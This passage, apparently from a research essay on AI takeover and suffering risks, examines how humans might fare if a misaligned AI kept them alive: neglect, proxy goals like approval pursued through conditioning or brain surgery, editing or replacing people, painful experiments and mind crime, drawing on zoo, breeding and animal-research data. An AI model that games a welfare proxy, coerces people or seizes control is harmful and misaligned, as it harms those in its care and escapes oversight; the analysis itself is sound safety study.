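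The same animals often live a long time. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 mammal species and found that 84% generally lived longer in zoos. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* reports that half of zoo king penguins live to nearly 21, compared with 13.5 in the wild, but that chemical markers of ageing advance faster in the zoo birds. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* found that polar bears have consistently survived better in zoos than in the wild. Yet in Bandeli and colleagues' data, the polar bears that paced did so for a median of 52% of observations, and fewer than half of the cubs born in captivity reached the age of one. An AI that judged human welfare by life expectancy could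 overlook similar problems on a much larger scale.

This evidence applies to humans only loosely. Pacing is an indirect sign of poor welfare, and the findings about travel concern carnivores, some of which cope well. Zoo-born red foxes, for example, are more likely to survive their first year than wild ones. However, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an assessment of fur farming, lists small, low and bare cages as hazards even for farmed mink, a species whose habits should make captivity easier for it. Zookeepers also care about their animals but may not know what they need, whereas an indifferent superintelligence would probably know exactly what was wrong with its shelters but might have no reason to fix them.

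Unlike a lone polar bear, humans in a shelter would also have each other. They could argue, teach, play music, fall in love and run a small society, providing much of their own novelty and challenge if the AI left them alone. In this respect, an inattentive custodian might be better for them than an attentive one with bad ideas. But they would still depend on the AI for things they couldn't improvise, such as antibiotics and a working air supply, and for enough room and contact with others to make a social life possible.

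### Neglect without a custodian

Without any AI deciding how to treat them, people could also lose what they need to live. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if no AI seeks power, as machines replace people in the economy, culture and government. About 60% of GDP in the United States pays for labour, and most people have money to buy things because they can do useful work. If AIs do the work instead, then by default the money goes elsewhere.

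States might also lose interest in their citizens. They have historically needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so. Oppressive societies that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed because they depended on human labour, a limit that would not apply to a society that relied on AI labour.

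Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of this future. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people remain rich through investments, government support or a basic income, but lose their influence over where the world is going. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and producers stop making things that only humans need. People might lack food even while mood-altering drugs and entertainment, such as virtual worlds, remain plentiful.

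Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". But people might not be fed, because farmers feed cattle for their economic value, and humans in the harsher version have none. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the same scenario as a flowchart in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic survival needs. It suggests that much of the response would have to be making sure those needs are met. This might cost little relative to the size of an AI economy, but here too the low cost doesn't explain why anyone would pay it.

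*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who could see their food supply disappearing would have good reason to interrupt the process while they still had votes, property and armies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so the warning might come late.

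### When neglect is worse than death

Neglect often kills, which limits how much suffering it can cause. Suppose a year of starvation is worth −1 and a year in a miserable but survivable shelter is worth −0.4. Someone who starves to death over two months loses about 0.17, while someone who spends thirty years in the shelter loses 12. Starving is worse than dying at once, but it amounts to a slow form of extinction. The shelter is a much worse fate because it lasts so much longer, even though each day in it is less bad.

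Most shelters would probably not be that miserable. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that humans are overwhelmingly more likely to die, and that most of the unlikely scenarios in which they survive would still be catastrophically bad for humanity. But individual people can still want to go on living after such a catastrophe. Evidence from locked-in patients suggests that people can adapt to severe dependence and confinement if they have care and company. Most people in a crowded, dull, permanent shelter with food, medicine and company would have poor lives, but ones that were still better than death.

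The danger is greatest for people whose problems cause pain without killing them. A custodian that responds only to threats to life would cure sepsis and ignore arthritis, toothache, nerve pain and severe depression. Some of these people would live long lives without relief and be worse off than if they had died, even if most of their neighbours were doing tolerably well. If the AI let people run their own clinics, they could avoid much of this suffering.

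Whether people could choose to die depends on which deaths the AI's preference covers. If the AI merely avoids killing people itself, or hardly pays attention to them, they could refuse food or find another way to die. The same is true in the gradual scenario, where nobody has an interest in keeping them alive. But an AI that objects to every human death would have a reason to prevent suicide, and it could force-feed people. Someone in untreated pain would then have to stay alive for as long as the AI could keep their body working.

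## Humans kept to satisfy preferences that miss their welfare

An AI might care what humans are like without caring whether their lives go well. It might want people to approve of it, to smile, or to behave like the people in its training data. An AI that merely neglected its captives would leave them to run their own lives inside their shelter, but one with preferences about them would have a reason to interfere, and after a takeover nobody could stop it.

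### How a stand-in for welfare becomes a goal

Developers who want an AI to improve people's lives cannot directly measure how well a life is going, so they reward a measurable proxy, such as the ratings users give the AI's answers. Training then strengthens whatever in the AI leads to high ratings. That could be concern for the users, a desire for the ratings themselves, or a desire for something that tends to accompany them, such as enthusiastic praise.

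While the AI is weak, these motives produce much the same behaviour, because being helpful is the easiest way to get a good rating. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not therefore 95 per cent nice. An AI can have many reasons to act nicely, and they think few of them would still help humanity once the AI could reshape the world. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* says that caring about "something about humans" may go along with keeping them alive and well at low intelligence, but that this correlation breaks when a superintelligence satisfies the preference very strongly.

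AI 2027, a fictional forecast from April 2025, includes an AI whose goal arose this way. DeepCent-2 wants to spend the rest of time gathering power, computing resources and the type of information that helped it solve tasks in training, which it once sought as a means to an end and now wants for its own sake. This goal would not lead it to keep humans, because it sees the people around it as an annoying obstacle. An AI with a proxy goal would want to keep humans only if the proxy were about them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt allows that an AI could end up with such a proxy, but he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

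### A worked example

Suppose an AI wants each person's approval to be as high as possible, and has a fixed number of units of effort to spend on each of them. It can spend c units on care, such as medicine, good food and company. It can also spend p units on pressure, meaning anything that makes people approve without improving their lives, such as conditioning or crude brain surgery. Care has diminishing returns. Pressure always works equally well, but it harms the person:

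approval = 20√c + 2p

welfare = 20√c − p

At zero welfare, the person's life is neither better nor worse for them than death. When the person already receives c units of care, one more raises approval by about 10/√c, while one more unit of pressure always raises it by 2. The AI therefore puts resources only into care until c reaches 25, and only into pressure after that.

| Effort per person | Care | Pressure | Approval | Welfare |
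|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 125 | 25 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 225 | 25 | 200 | 500 | −100 |

Up to 25 units, approval and welfare are equal. Developers who tested the AI only in that range would see it help people without pressuring them, so its behaviour would give them no evidence that it was pursuing approval rather than welfare. Beyond 25 units, approval keeps rising while the person's welfare falls, and beyond 125 units the person would be better off dead.

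The numbers are invented, and the bottom row assumes that pressure hurts people. If pressure did no harm, welfare would stay at 100 however much the AI spent. If pressure worked by making people feel good, welfare might rise, at least on the view that only feelings matter. So the example gives a reason to expect approval and welfare to diverge under strong optimization, but not to expect welfare to fall below zero.

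The AI might also find something that gives it approval for less effort than a human does. Suppose it can build a creature that gives 500 units of approval for 5 units of effort. Getting 500 units of approval from one miserable human takes 225 units of effort, which could instead run 45 of these creatures and produce 22,500 units of approval. The AI would keep the human only if it wanted approval from existing people in particular, rather than from any source.

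### Perverse instantiation and forced happiness

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI meets the literal criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers rule out interfering with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

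These examples are equally grotesque, but they would feel very different. Someone with electrodes in their pleasure centres presumably feels wonderful, while someone with a paralysed face could be feeling anything, including agony, and be unable to show it. A proxy that an observer can check from outside, such as a smile, praise or a rating, is therefore more dangerous than a crude measure of pleasure.

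An AI that wanted praise might still make people content, because miserable people tend to complain and contentment could be the easiest way to prevent that. This seems plausible if the AI can alter brains precisely. A less skilled AI might rely on fear, which human dictators have used to get a great deal of praise.

Forced happiness is an extreme version of Nagel's case of the contented, brain-injured man. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a person kept happy by electrodes has an excellent life. On most other views, that person has suffered a severe loss but, like Nagel's man, would not be better off dead.

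Yudkowsky and Soares describe a milder failure in which an AI has almost all human values but lacks the preference for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't think this would happen, because developers skilled enough to load every value except one could almost surely have kept the AI from acting until they finished. People might enjoy every repetition if they forgot the earlier ones, but if they remembered, a day they once loved would become unbearable.

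### Edited people and their replacements

Christiano argued that AIs might well care slightly about humans. Soares replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he thinks such an AI might well adjust humanity to its own taste, as conservationists might adjust nature, and he doesn't count the resulting "facsimile" as survival.

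Soares says existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy whatever preference the AI had. This seems right if the AI is free to choose. Evolution and personal history made people what they are, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were exactly what an AI with different values wanted most.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that develops traits resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve, which could look humane to an observer during training. Once superintelligent, it might pursue its curiosity in a strange, unconscious way while keeping a version of humanity it had edited to its liking.

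One of the two endings of AI 2027 gives the best-known picture of such a replacement. In mid-2030 an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. Later, bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms all day. They look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of all of it, because this satisfies some of the drives of an AI called Agent-4.

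Nobody who was alive at the takeover lives in those offices. Humanity is extinct, though some brain scans remain in storage, and the people who died are not suffering. A reader of Greenblatt's notes expects a similar outcome from an AI that absorbed some of its developers' goals about humans. The reader imagines crude simulated people constantly telling the AI "amazing work".

The creatures' lives might be good or bad. They look happy, but that is weak evidence that they are, because they were designed to look happy and Agent-4's drives require only their excited approval. If vast numbers of them suffered, the result would be an s-risk rather than a case of custody.

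An AI could also edit living people instead of replacing them. A small edit might leave someone recognisably the same person and able to regret the change. A very large one might leave a different person in the same body, which is why Greenblatt's estimates count some rewiring as death. Edits between these extremes are the most worrying for the people edited, because they could still suffer from whatever the AI had done badly.

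### What breeding has done to dogs and chickens

Selective breeding offers some evidence of what happens to a creature when a more powerful one has preferences about it. Many people like dogs with flat faces, for example, but these dogs often have narrow nostrils and a thick soft palate, which obstruct their breathing. Vets call this disease brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome. Dogs with it can struggle to exercise, sleep or cope with heat, and in severe cases they may collapse or die.

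Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, examined 898 dogs of 14 short-skulled breeds in the UK. They listened to each dog's breathing before and after a three-minute run. Only 10.9% of the Pekingese and 17.4% of the Japanese Chins had no signs of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). An earlier study, which they use for comparison, found no signs in 7% of Pugs, 10% of French Bulldogs and 10.9% of Bulldogs.

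The other 90% or so include mild cases, in which a vet can hear the noise only through a stethoscope, so they were not necessarily all suffering. *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* groups mild cases with healthy dogs and reports that 77% of 810 dogs had no clinically significant disease. These dogs had all taken part in a breeding test, so they may have been healthier than average. Even so, 46% of the 563 dogs whose nostrils were graded had moderately or severely narrow nostrils.

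Breeding for a short skull does not always produce the disease. None of the Maltese or Pomeranians in the British study had a clinically significant case, and King Charles Spaniels had less disease than their very flat faces would suggest. But Tomlinson and colleagues note that vets have found it difficult to assess the disease objectively, because people came to regard its signs as normal for the breed. An AI could likewise mistake signs of poor welfare for normal human traits if it compared people only with one another, or with its own idea of what humans should be like.

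Chickens have fared worse. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, report that the growth rate of meat chickens, or broilers, rose from 25 to 100 grams a day over fifty years of breeding. They assessed the gait of about 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter, at an average age of 40 days. Of the birds that the survey represented, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though all the companies involved had a policy of culling lame birds.

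Birds that walk this badly can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame birds chose feed with painkillers in it, and others in which they walked better after receiving painkillers.

Much of the problem comes from how fast broilers grow. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) describes an experiment that kept several types of bird under similar conditions. Between 27% and 39% of the birds from fast-growing types were obviously lame, compared with 10% of a type that gained weight about a quarter more slowly. Farmers also restrict the feed of broilers' parents, which can leave the parents chronically hungry.

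*Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, however, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production in Danish data. It examined birds that had died or that farmers had put down, so it is weaker evidence of how well the living birds could walk.

The dogs are a closer parallel to this route than the chickens, because broiler breeders want meat and don't particularly care what the bird is like. Most people who keep a Pug presumably love it and want it to be well. Their preference for its face still did harm, because breeders can't select for the face without also changing the anatomy behind it.

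A superintelligence might be able to design a flat face with a clear airway, but it would do so only if it had some reason to want the creature to breathe comfortably. Chicken breeders made one leg disorder, tibial dyschondroplasia, less common by selecting against it, which suggests that deliberate effort can reduce such side effects. An AI that cared only about approval would fix the defects that reduced approval and might leave the rest.

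Breeding also differs from editing because it changes descendants rather than living individuals, as when wolves' descendants became Pugs over many generations. If an AI bred humans, the people alive at the takeover could live out their lives unchanged, and the harm would fall on their descendants, who would never have known anything else. We can therefore infer little from the animal evidence about what would happen to an adult whose brain an AI altered.

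### When almost correct values are worse than unrelated ones

If most of the danger comes from an AI that cares about humans in slightly the wrong way, an AI with no interest in them might be safer in one respect. Brian Tomasik makes an argument of this kind on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses the term "near miss" for a case in which developers get an AI's values almost right and the remaining error leads to disaster. Such an AI might create enormous numbers of creatures that humans sympathise with and get something about them wrong, whereas an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to create them.

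In Tomasik's more realistic example, humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects this AI to cause far less suffering per mind than one with exactly reversed goals, because it isn't trying to cause any.

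Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a curve. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because the AI's values have nothing to do with human ones, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so better research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on. He suggests that people worried about near misses could do more good by researching how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

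Near misses also happen without AI. Tomasik cites the custom, especially among Buddhists, of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy. The custom created a trade in which hunters trap birds, keep them in terrible conditions, sell them for release, then catch them again. If nobody cared about animals, this trade would not exist. But Tomasik assumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes.

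Tomasik has similar doubts about AI, and says he has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. A near-miss AI might capture human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, whereas an AI with the goal of making paperclips would simulate minds in unbearable pain if that helped its calculations. A near-miss AI might also be wrong about what makes something conscious, and so create far fewer minds that could suffer.

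His argument is mostly about new minds. As for the people already alive at a takeover, an AI with unrelated values would probably kill them, which limits how badly things could go for them. An AI with almost correct values would be more likely to keep them alive, which raises the chance of lives much worse than death as well as lives much better than it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of near misses in which the survivors might suffer. In one, the AI keeps people apart so they can't kill each other and grants each person wishes within a limited energy budget. All but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives. In another, the AI uploads everyone into a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment rule the others until the stars die out.

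### The cases under the four criteria

The table compares the cases by intensity, duration, chance of relief and option to die. The entries are judgements about imaginary situations, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

| Case | Intensity | Duration | Chance of relief | Option to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the pleasure centres | No suffering, but the loss of almost everything else | As long as the AI maintains the body | Nothing to relieve, and no way back | Of little use, since the person would never want it |
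| Fixed smiles or forced praise | Anything up to agony | As long as the AI values the display | Low, because the person can't complain | Probably none, if the AI wants the display to go on |
| Approving creatures in place of humans | None for the humans after they die; unknown for the creatures | Over for the humans at the takeover | Does not arise for the humans | Does not arise for the humans |
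| The same "best" day forever | Low if people forget each day, rising if they remember | Unlimited | Low, because the AI sees nothing wrong | Depends on whether the AI also values letting people die |
| Wishes without guidance | Mixed, and severe for some | Until another wish changes things | Fair, if the person can still wish sensibly | Yes, if the person can still make the wish |
| Uploads under a human ruler | Depends on the ruler | Possibly until the stars die out | Depends on the ruler | The ruler decides |
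| Tomasik's mentally ill new minds | High for many | Unknown | Low, because the AI takes them to be happy | Unknown |

Only some of these outcomes would be worse than death for a person alive at the takeover. In the clearest examples of distorted preferences, the electrodes and the approving creatures, people either feel fine or no longer exist. Both outcomes would be terrible losses, but for those people they would be more like death than torment.

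The cases of the fixed smile and the human ruler could be much worse. The smiling captives would have to remain capable of suffering, and the AI would have to get what it wanted from them whether or not they suffered. This is most likely with an AI that values outward behaviour and insists on keeping existing people, but the AI would also have to be unable or unwilling to make them content. That last condition might hold briefly after a takeover, while the AI was still learning to alter brains. It is harder to see why it would hold for centuries, unless the AI had some rule against altering them.

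The AI has stopped interfering, but the ruler's subjects could still suffer because of the ruler, a human whom nobody can remove from power.

### Whether an AI might respect what people want

All of this assumes that the AI has its own idea of what humans should be like. It might instead care about what existing people want for themselves. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that an AI with messy values, vaguely inspired by human culture, could well come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they already exist, even though it would not want to create them if there were none.

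Greenblatt makes a similar argument from human behaviour. Even people who care mostly about producing the best overall result would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He thinks this type of respect is fairly natural for an AI to pick up, though he doesn't claim it is guaranteed.

If he is right, the argument about replacement fails, because replacing a person with someone more agreeable doesn't respect that person's wishes. People could also refuse to let the AI alter them. And an AI that respected each person's wishes would presumably let them die if they wanted to.

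Soares answers that the AI's other preferences would distort such a weak preference too. He and Yudkowsky also doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from the ideas they come across. They suspect that doing so is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and a tribal past. An AI that picked up preferences indiscriminately would find ideas of hell as well as heaven in its training data, and would care about both.

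They add that even "free people getting what they want" would allow an AI to interfere. It could let humanity grow and change but keep nudging people towards its own odd tastes. People would then get what they wanted, but the AI would have influenced what they wanted. To rule this out, the AI would have to give weight to the wishes people had before it began to influence them, including wishes about how they might change.

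Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity could solve this problem one day, but not with present methods, and not in a race between companies or governments. Developers would not need to list every human value, because they could try to make the AI care about what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser.

People bred some wolves into corgis and left others in the forest, and many of those who love wild wolves would object to improving them. Soares expects that restraint to weaken as the power to edit nature grows, though nobody can yet check whether he is right. Even if he is, his argument is mainly a reason to doubt that people would remain as they are. An AI's other preferences could distort its concern for humans in countless ways, few of which have any special connection with pain.

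## Humans kept as subjects of experiments

An AI might also keep people alive to study them. It would then have no preference about how they felt, and would treat them in whatever way best answered its questions. It could answer some questions by watching people go about their day, but others might require frightening, injuring or isolating them.

### What humans could tell an AI

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) contains the fullest list of such questions. It is an open letter written to persuade an unfriendly AI to spare humanity, and Turchin estimates that it has about a 1% chance of making such an AI safer.

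His main informational argument concerns aliens. An AI that planned to spread through space would want to know what it might meet there. Space contains enormous numbers of planets but no visible sign of other civilisations, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox. Turchin suggests that the AI could work on it by simulating the human past to see how likely its own development was, and then use the results to model the AIs that aliens might have built. Roughly, it would want to estimate

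alien AIs = suitable planets × chance that life arises × chance that life becomes intelligent × chance that intelligent life builds an AI before dying out.

Humans are good evidence about only the last of these chances, but that chance could matter a great deal. If half of all simulated histories produced an AI, rather than one in a thousand, the AI should expect five hundred times as many rivals. It could not learn the proportion from its own past alone, because every AI has a past in which somebody built it.

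The AI might also learn from simulated histories how it came to have its goals, and whether a slightly different project would have produced an AI with different ones. Humans are the only known evolved minds to have developed advanced technology, so studying how they bargain, keep promises and respond to threats might help the AI predict how aliens would behave.

Turchin adds that each person holds unique information, which the AI could save with few resources by uploading the person but could almost never reconstruct later. He also appeals to trade with aliens and to option value, as described earlier. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* also makes an option-value argument, based on uncertainty about what other civilisations are like and what norms they follow, but offers it only as a possible route to a "conditional and temporary reprieve".

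Turchin estimates that a space station for everyone would need about ten tonnes of material per person, but that a few milligrams of computing material could store information about humans. An AI that wanted only the information could store it instead of building the station. Turchin also advises an AI that must kill humanity to freeze or scan people's brains first, so that it can bring them back if they turn out to be useful.

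The value of humans as information does not depend on whether they enjoy their lives. Turchin does ask the AI to treat people well, but for other reasons, such as the possibility that it is in a simulation whose owners are testing its benevolence. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, another attempt to persuade a future AI, worried that such arguments might reduce the risk of extinction but raise s-risk, because they may not encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living.

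Research on humans would cause serious suffering only if it required living or at least conscious subjects, its procedures hurt them, the AI gave their pain little weight, and the research continued.

### Whether the AI would need living people

An AI would already have an enormous record of human behaviour in books, messages, medical files and video. To learn what people would have done in other circumstances, it would need either experiments or a good model of human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could also build more interesting minds to study.

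*Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* asks readers for examples of the claim that AI is no big risk because it will always need something humans have. In the discussion that followed, one reader defended a version based on studying aliens, and another listed ways to do the same research with fewer resources. The AI could study other AIs, which would exist anyway and might differ from one another more than humans do. It could also study animals, design new life forms to test particular hypotheses, or raise a few humans from scratch.

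*AI Needs Us?* argues that human civilisation is too complex to simulate. It cites Berry's calculation that predicting the 56th in a series of collisions requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. Such complexity might well prevent an AI from reproducing one particular history, but the AI could still learn how histories usually go, just as people know that January will be colder than July without being able to forecast the weather on a given day. Studying living humans would not solve the problem either, since they would show the AI only one history at a time.

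Early on, the AI might need living people for experiments because it could not yet scan or model them well enough. It would have a reason to keep them for years or decades, but less reason once it had good models. If the models behaved like people, it would not matter to the AI whether they were conscious, but conscious models could suffer greatly in the experiments.

### Whether the research would hurt

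Much research on humans would be harmless, and some would require the AI to leave people alone. Fear and pain change how people behave, so an AI studying how they normally live would get worse data by tormenting them. Turchin quotes a Reddit user who imagines humans as livestock in a pleasant shelter, producing some kind of information that they might not understand. The worst case this user can realistically imagine is farming people for parts such as brain tissue, although breeding whole humans for that would probably soon become unnecessary.

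Other questions are about suffering itself. An AI that expected to fight or bargain with evolved minds might want to know how they behave in a famine, what they would give up to save their children, or how much pain makes them surrender. It could not answer these questions while keeping its subjects comfortable. To get accurate answers, it might also need them to believe the danger was real and nobody was coming to help.

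Whether the AI ran such experiments would depend on how much weight it gave to the pain they caused. Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence with no rivals. If it had nothing to gain from cooperating with others, it would have no strategic reason to empathise with them. Any concern it had for people would probably come from its training.

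Even slight concern for its subjects would lead an AI to use an anaesthetic, or simply ask people, whenever that gave the same answer. This would prevent a lot of suffering and, like comfort in the shelters discussed earlier, would take few extra resources. But if the AI wants to study pain itself, it cannot remove the pain, so it would spare its subjects only if its concern for them outweighed its interest in the answer.

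An AI that cared about suffering might still cause it if avoiding it took too long. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that wants as much happiness as possible and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. It might use robots that suffer if designing painless ones took longer. The same reasoning could lead it to run a painful experiment rather than wait for a painless one.

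### What animal research suggests

Humans already experiment on animals that cannot stop them. Researchers in Great Britain carried out 1.32 million experimental procedures on animals in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). Of these, 1.3% were severe, meaning they caused a major departure from the animal's usual health and well-being. Another 28.9% were moderate, and most of the rest were mild or caused less suffering than inserting a needle.

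The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the European Union and Norway, where 8.7% of 8.08 million uses of animals in 2023 were severe. The two figures cover different years and different mixtures of research. In Europe, the severe share ranged from 0.1% in higher education to 97.4% in one group of toxicity tests. We therefore can't use either average as a forecast for an AI, because its experiments might be closer to either end of that range.

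The British share was 3.4% in 2024, and most of the fall seems to have come from new ways of testing batches of potentially lethal substances. Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, which defends the use of animals where no alternative exists, describes this change in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to annual statistics on scientific procedures on living animals 2025*. The number of mice used to test the potency of batches fell from 52,213 to 412. Severe outcomes in regulatory tests fell from more than 35,000 to 3,500, which accounts for nearly all of the national decline of roughly 32,000, based on the Home Office percentages.

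A superintelligence could probably invent such replacements much faster than humans do, but it would need a reason to look for and use them. Some laboratories produce antibodies by growing cells in a mouse's abdomen and collecting the fluid. In Europe, 95.1% of these uses were severe in 2023, and almost all were in France. Nobody in Great Britain used this method in 2025, and the Home Office notes that an animal-free alternative exists.

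British law also limits experiments on animals. Researchers need a licence, which the government does not grant for testing chemicals used only in cosmetics. Anyone who wants to use a cat, dog, horse or primate must show that no other species is suitable. These rules probably come partly from sympathy, which seems to be stronger for dogs than for fish. The European Commission says European law gives primates extra protection partly because they are genetically close to humans and have a high capacity for pain and distress. An AI that experimented on humans might not feel close to them.

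Sympathy and law also affect what happens during a procedure. The Home Office would class most surgery as moderate if the animal had a general anaesthetic and good pain relief afterwards. Without them, much of it would presumably be severe. In 4% of the British procedures, the animal was under anaesthetic throughout and never woke up.

After a takeover, no inspector could refuse the AI a licence, and it would not need the public's trust, which British research organisations say they want to keep. Without these restraints, the share of experiments classed as severe would probably be higher, but the statistics cannot show by how much because they cover only researchers who work under licensing laws. The need for reliable results would still restrain an AI that had no sympathy for its subjects.

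The comparison also leaves out harm from housing and transport, which the British severity ratings exclude. Captive humans might suffer more from the years between experiments than from the experiments themselves.

### How many subjects, and for how long

The reader who defended the argument about aliens thought humans would remain informative for billions of years, because aliens could threaten the AI's existence and humans are a large and complicated clue about them. Other readers replied that a single generation would provide more than enough data, and that even if there were always more to learn from humans, studying them would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could do. The defender conceded that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens.

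Simple statistics support the sceptics. Suppose the AI wants to know what share of people would surrender in some situation, and the true share is about half. With n randomly chosen subjects, the typical error of its estimate is 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points with 100 subjects, 0.5 with 10,000, and 0.05 with a million. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many people, so the AI would soon learn more by studying a different question than by adding subjects.

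An AI that kept people only for research might keep very few of them. If it kept 10,000 out of eight billion, a person alive at the takeover would have a 1 in 800,000 chance of being among them. This motive would not keep the others alive.

The few who remained could fare very badly, because the same calculation doesn't account for how many questions the AI has. A million experiments with 10,000 subjects each would require ten billion trials. That is a little over one trial per person if everyone now alive shares them, but a million each for 10,000 captives. Nobody could complete that many in an ordinary lifetime, and people would no longer react normally after even a few hundred. The AI would need to replace them, perhaps by breeding more humans or restarting fresh copies of uploads.

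The need for fresh subjects might limit how long any one person suffered, because the AI would have no reason to keep someone alive or go on hurting them once they were no longer useful. The danger is greatest in long studies, such as one on how people cope with decades of hopelessness. The AI would then have reason to prevent suicide, since each death would remove a subject, and to withhold relief, since relief would spoil the result.

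### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "mind crime" to mean harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. In his example, as Sotala and Gloor summarise it, an AI might simulate humans in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology and societies, and then destroy them.

An AI might experiment on people without intending to. To predict what someone will do, it might build a model of their mind so detailed that the model is itself a person. The model could be a person without being an exact copy of anyone, and the AI might run many versions of it to see how each responds. A more efficient AI might instead reason about a range of possible people at once, without modeling any single mind in detail, but nobody knows how much detail a model needs before it can feel anything.

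Yudkowsky has proposed a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, that would label a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The AI would run only programs with the first label. A test that labelled every program "don't know" would never endanger a person, but it would stop the AI from running anything. A useful test would have to approve some complicated models of human behaviour without ever approving a conscious one. Nobody has found such a test, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to use one.

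*AI Needs Us?* argues that an accurate simulation of living beings would have to be so detailed that it became conscious. If that is right, an AI could avoid mind crime only by accepting less accurate predictions. But some philosophers think that no computer program could be conscious, which would mean that simulated people cannot suffer, however accurate the simulation.

Simulated animals could suffer too. An AI might model the evolution of life on Earth to find out which step towards a spacefaring civilisation is the hardest (the Great Filter). Sotala and Gloor warn that this could recreate the suffering of wild animals throughout evolutionary history. An AI that valued only human welfare might have no reason to avoid running such a simulation.

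A faithful simulation of human history would include plagues, famines and slavery, but also friendships, harvests and weddings. Many of the people in it might have lives worth living, though often short ones. Experiments on fear or despair could be worse for their subjects, because the AI would choose conditions to produce those emotions and could repeat the worst ones as often as it liked.

Diminishing returns are much less reassuring here. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. An AI that used only a billionth of that capacity for research could run 10¹⁶ minds at once, more than a million times the number of people now alive. If a substantial fraction of those minds suffered severely, the result would be an s-risk.

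An AI could run these experiments on simulated people even if it had killed everyone, by keeping the records and starting the simulations centuries later, when it had more computing power. The victims would be new people unless the AI ran scans of the dead's own brains, but their suffering still matters when judging how good or bad extinction would be. Sparing humanity would not protect simulated people either, since an AI could run the same experiments on them while keeping every living person comfortable.

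## Deliberate harm: threats, spite and reversed goals

In the cases so far, people suffer because the AI overlooks their welfare or wants something else more. An AI might also hurt people on purpose, either to extract something from someone who cares about them or because it wants them to suffer. It would then have a reason to keep them alive and refuse them relief, so deliberate harm could produce the worst forms of custody, though it also requires the most unusual motives.

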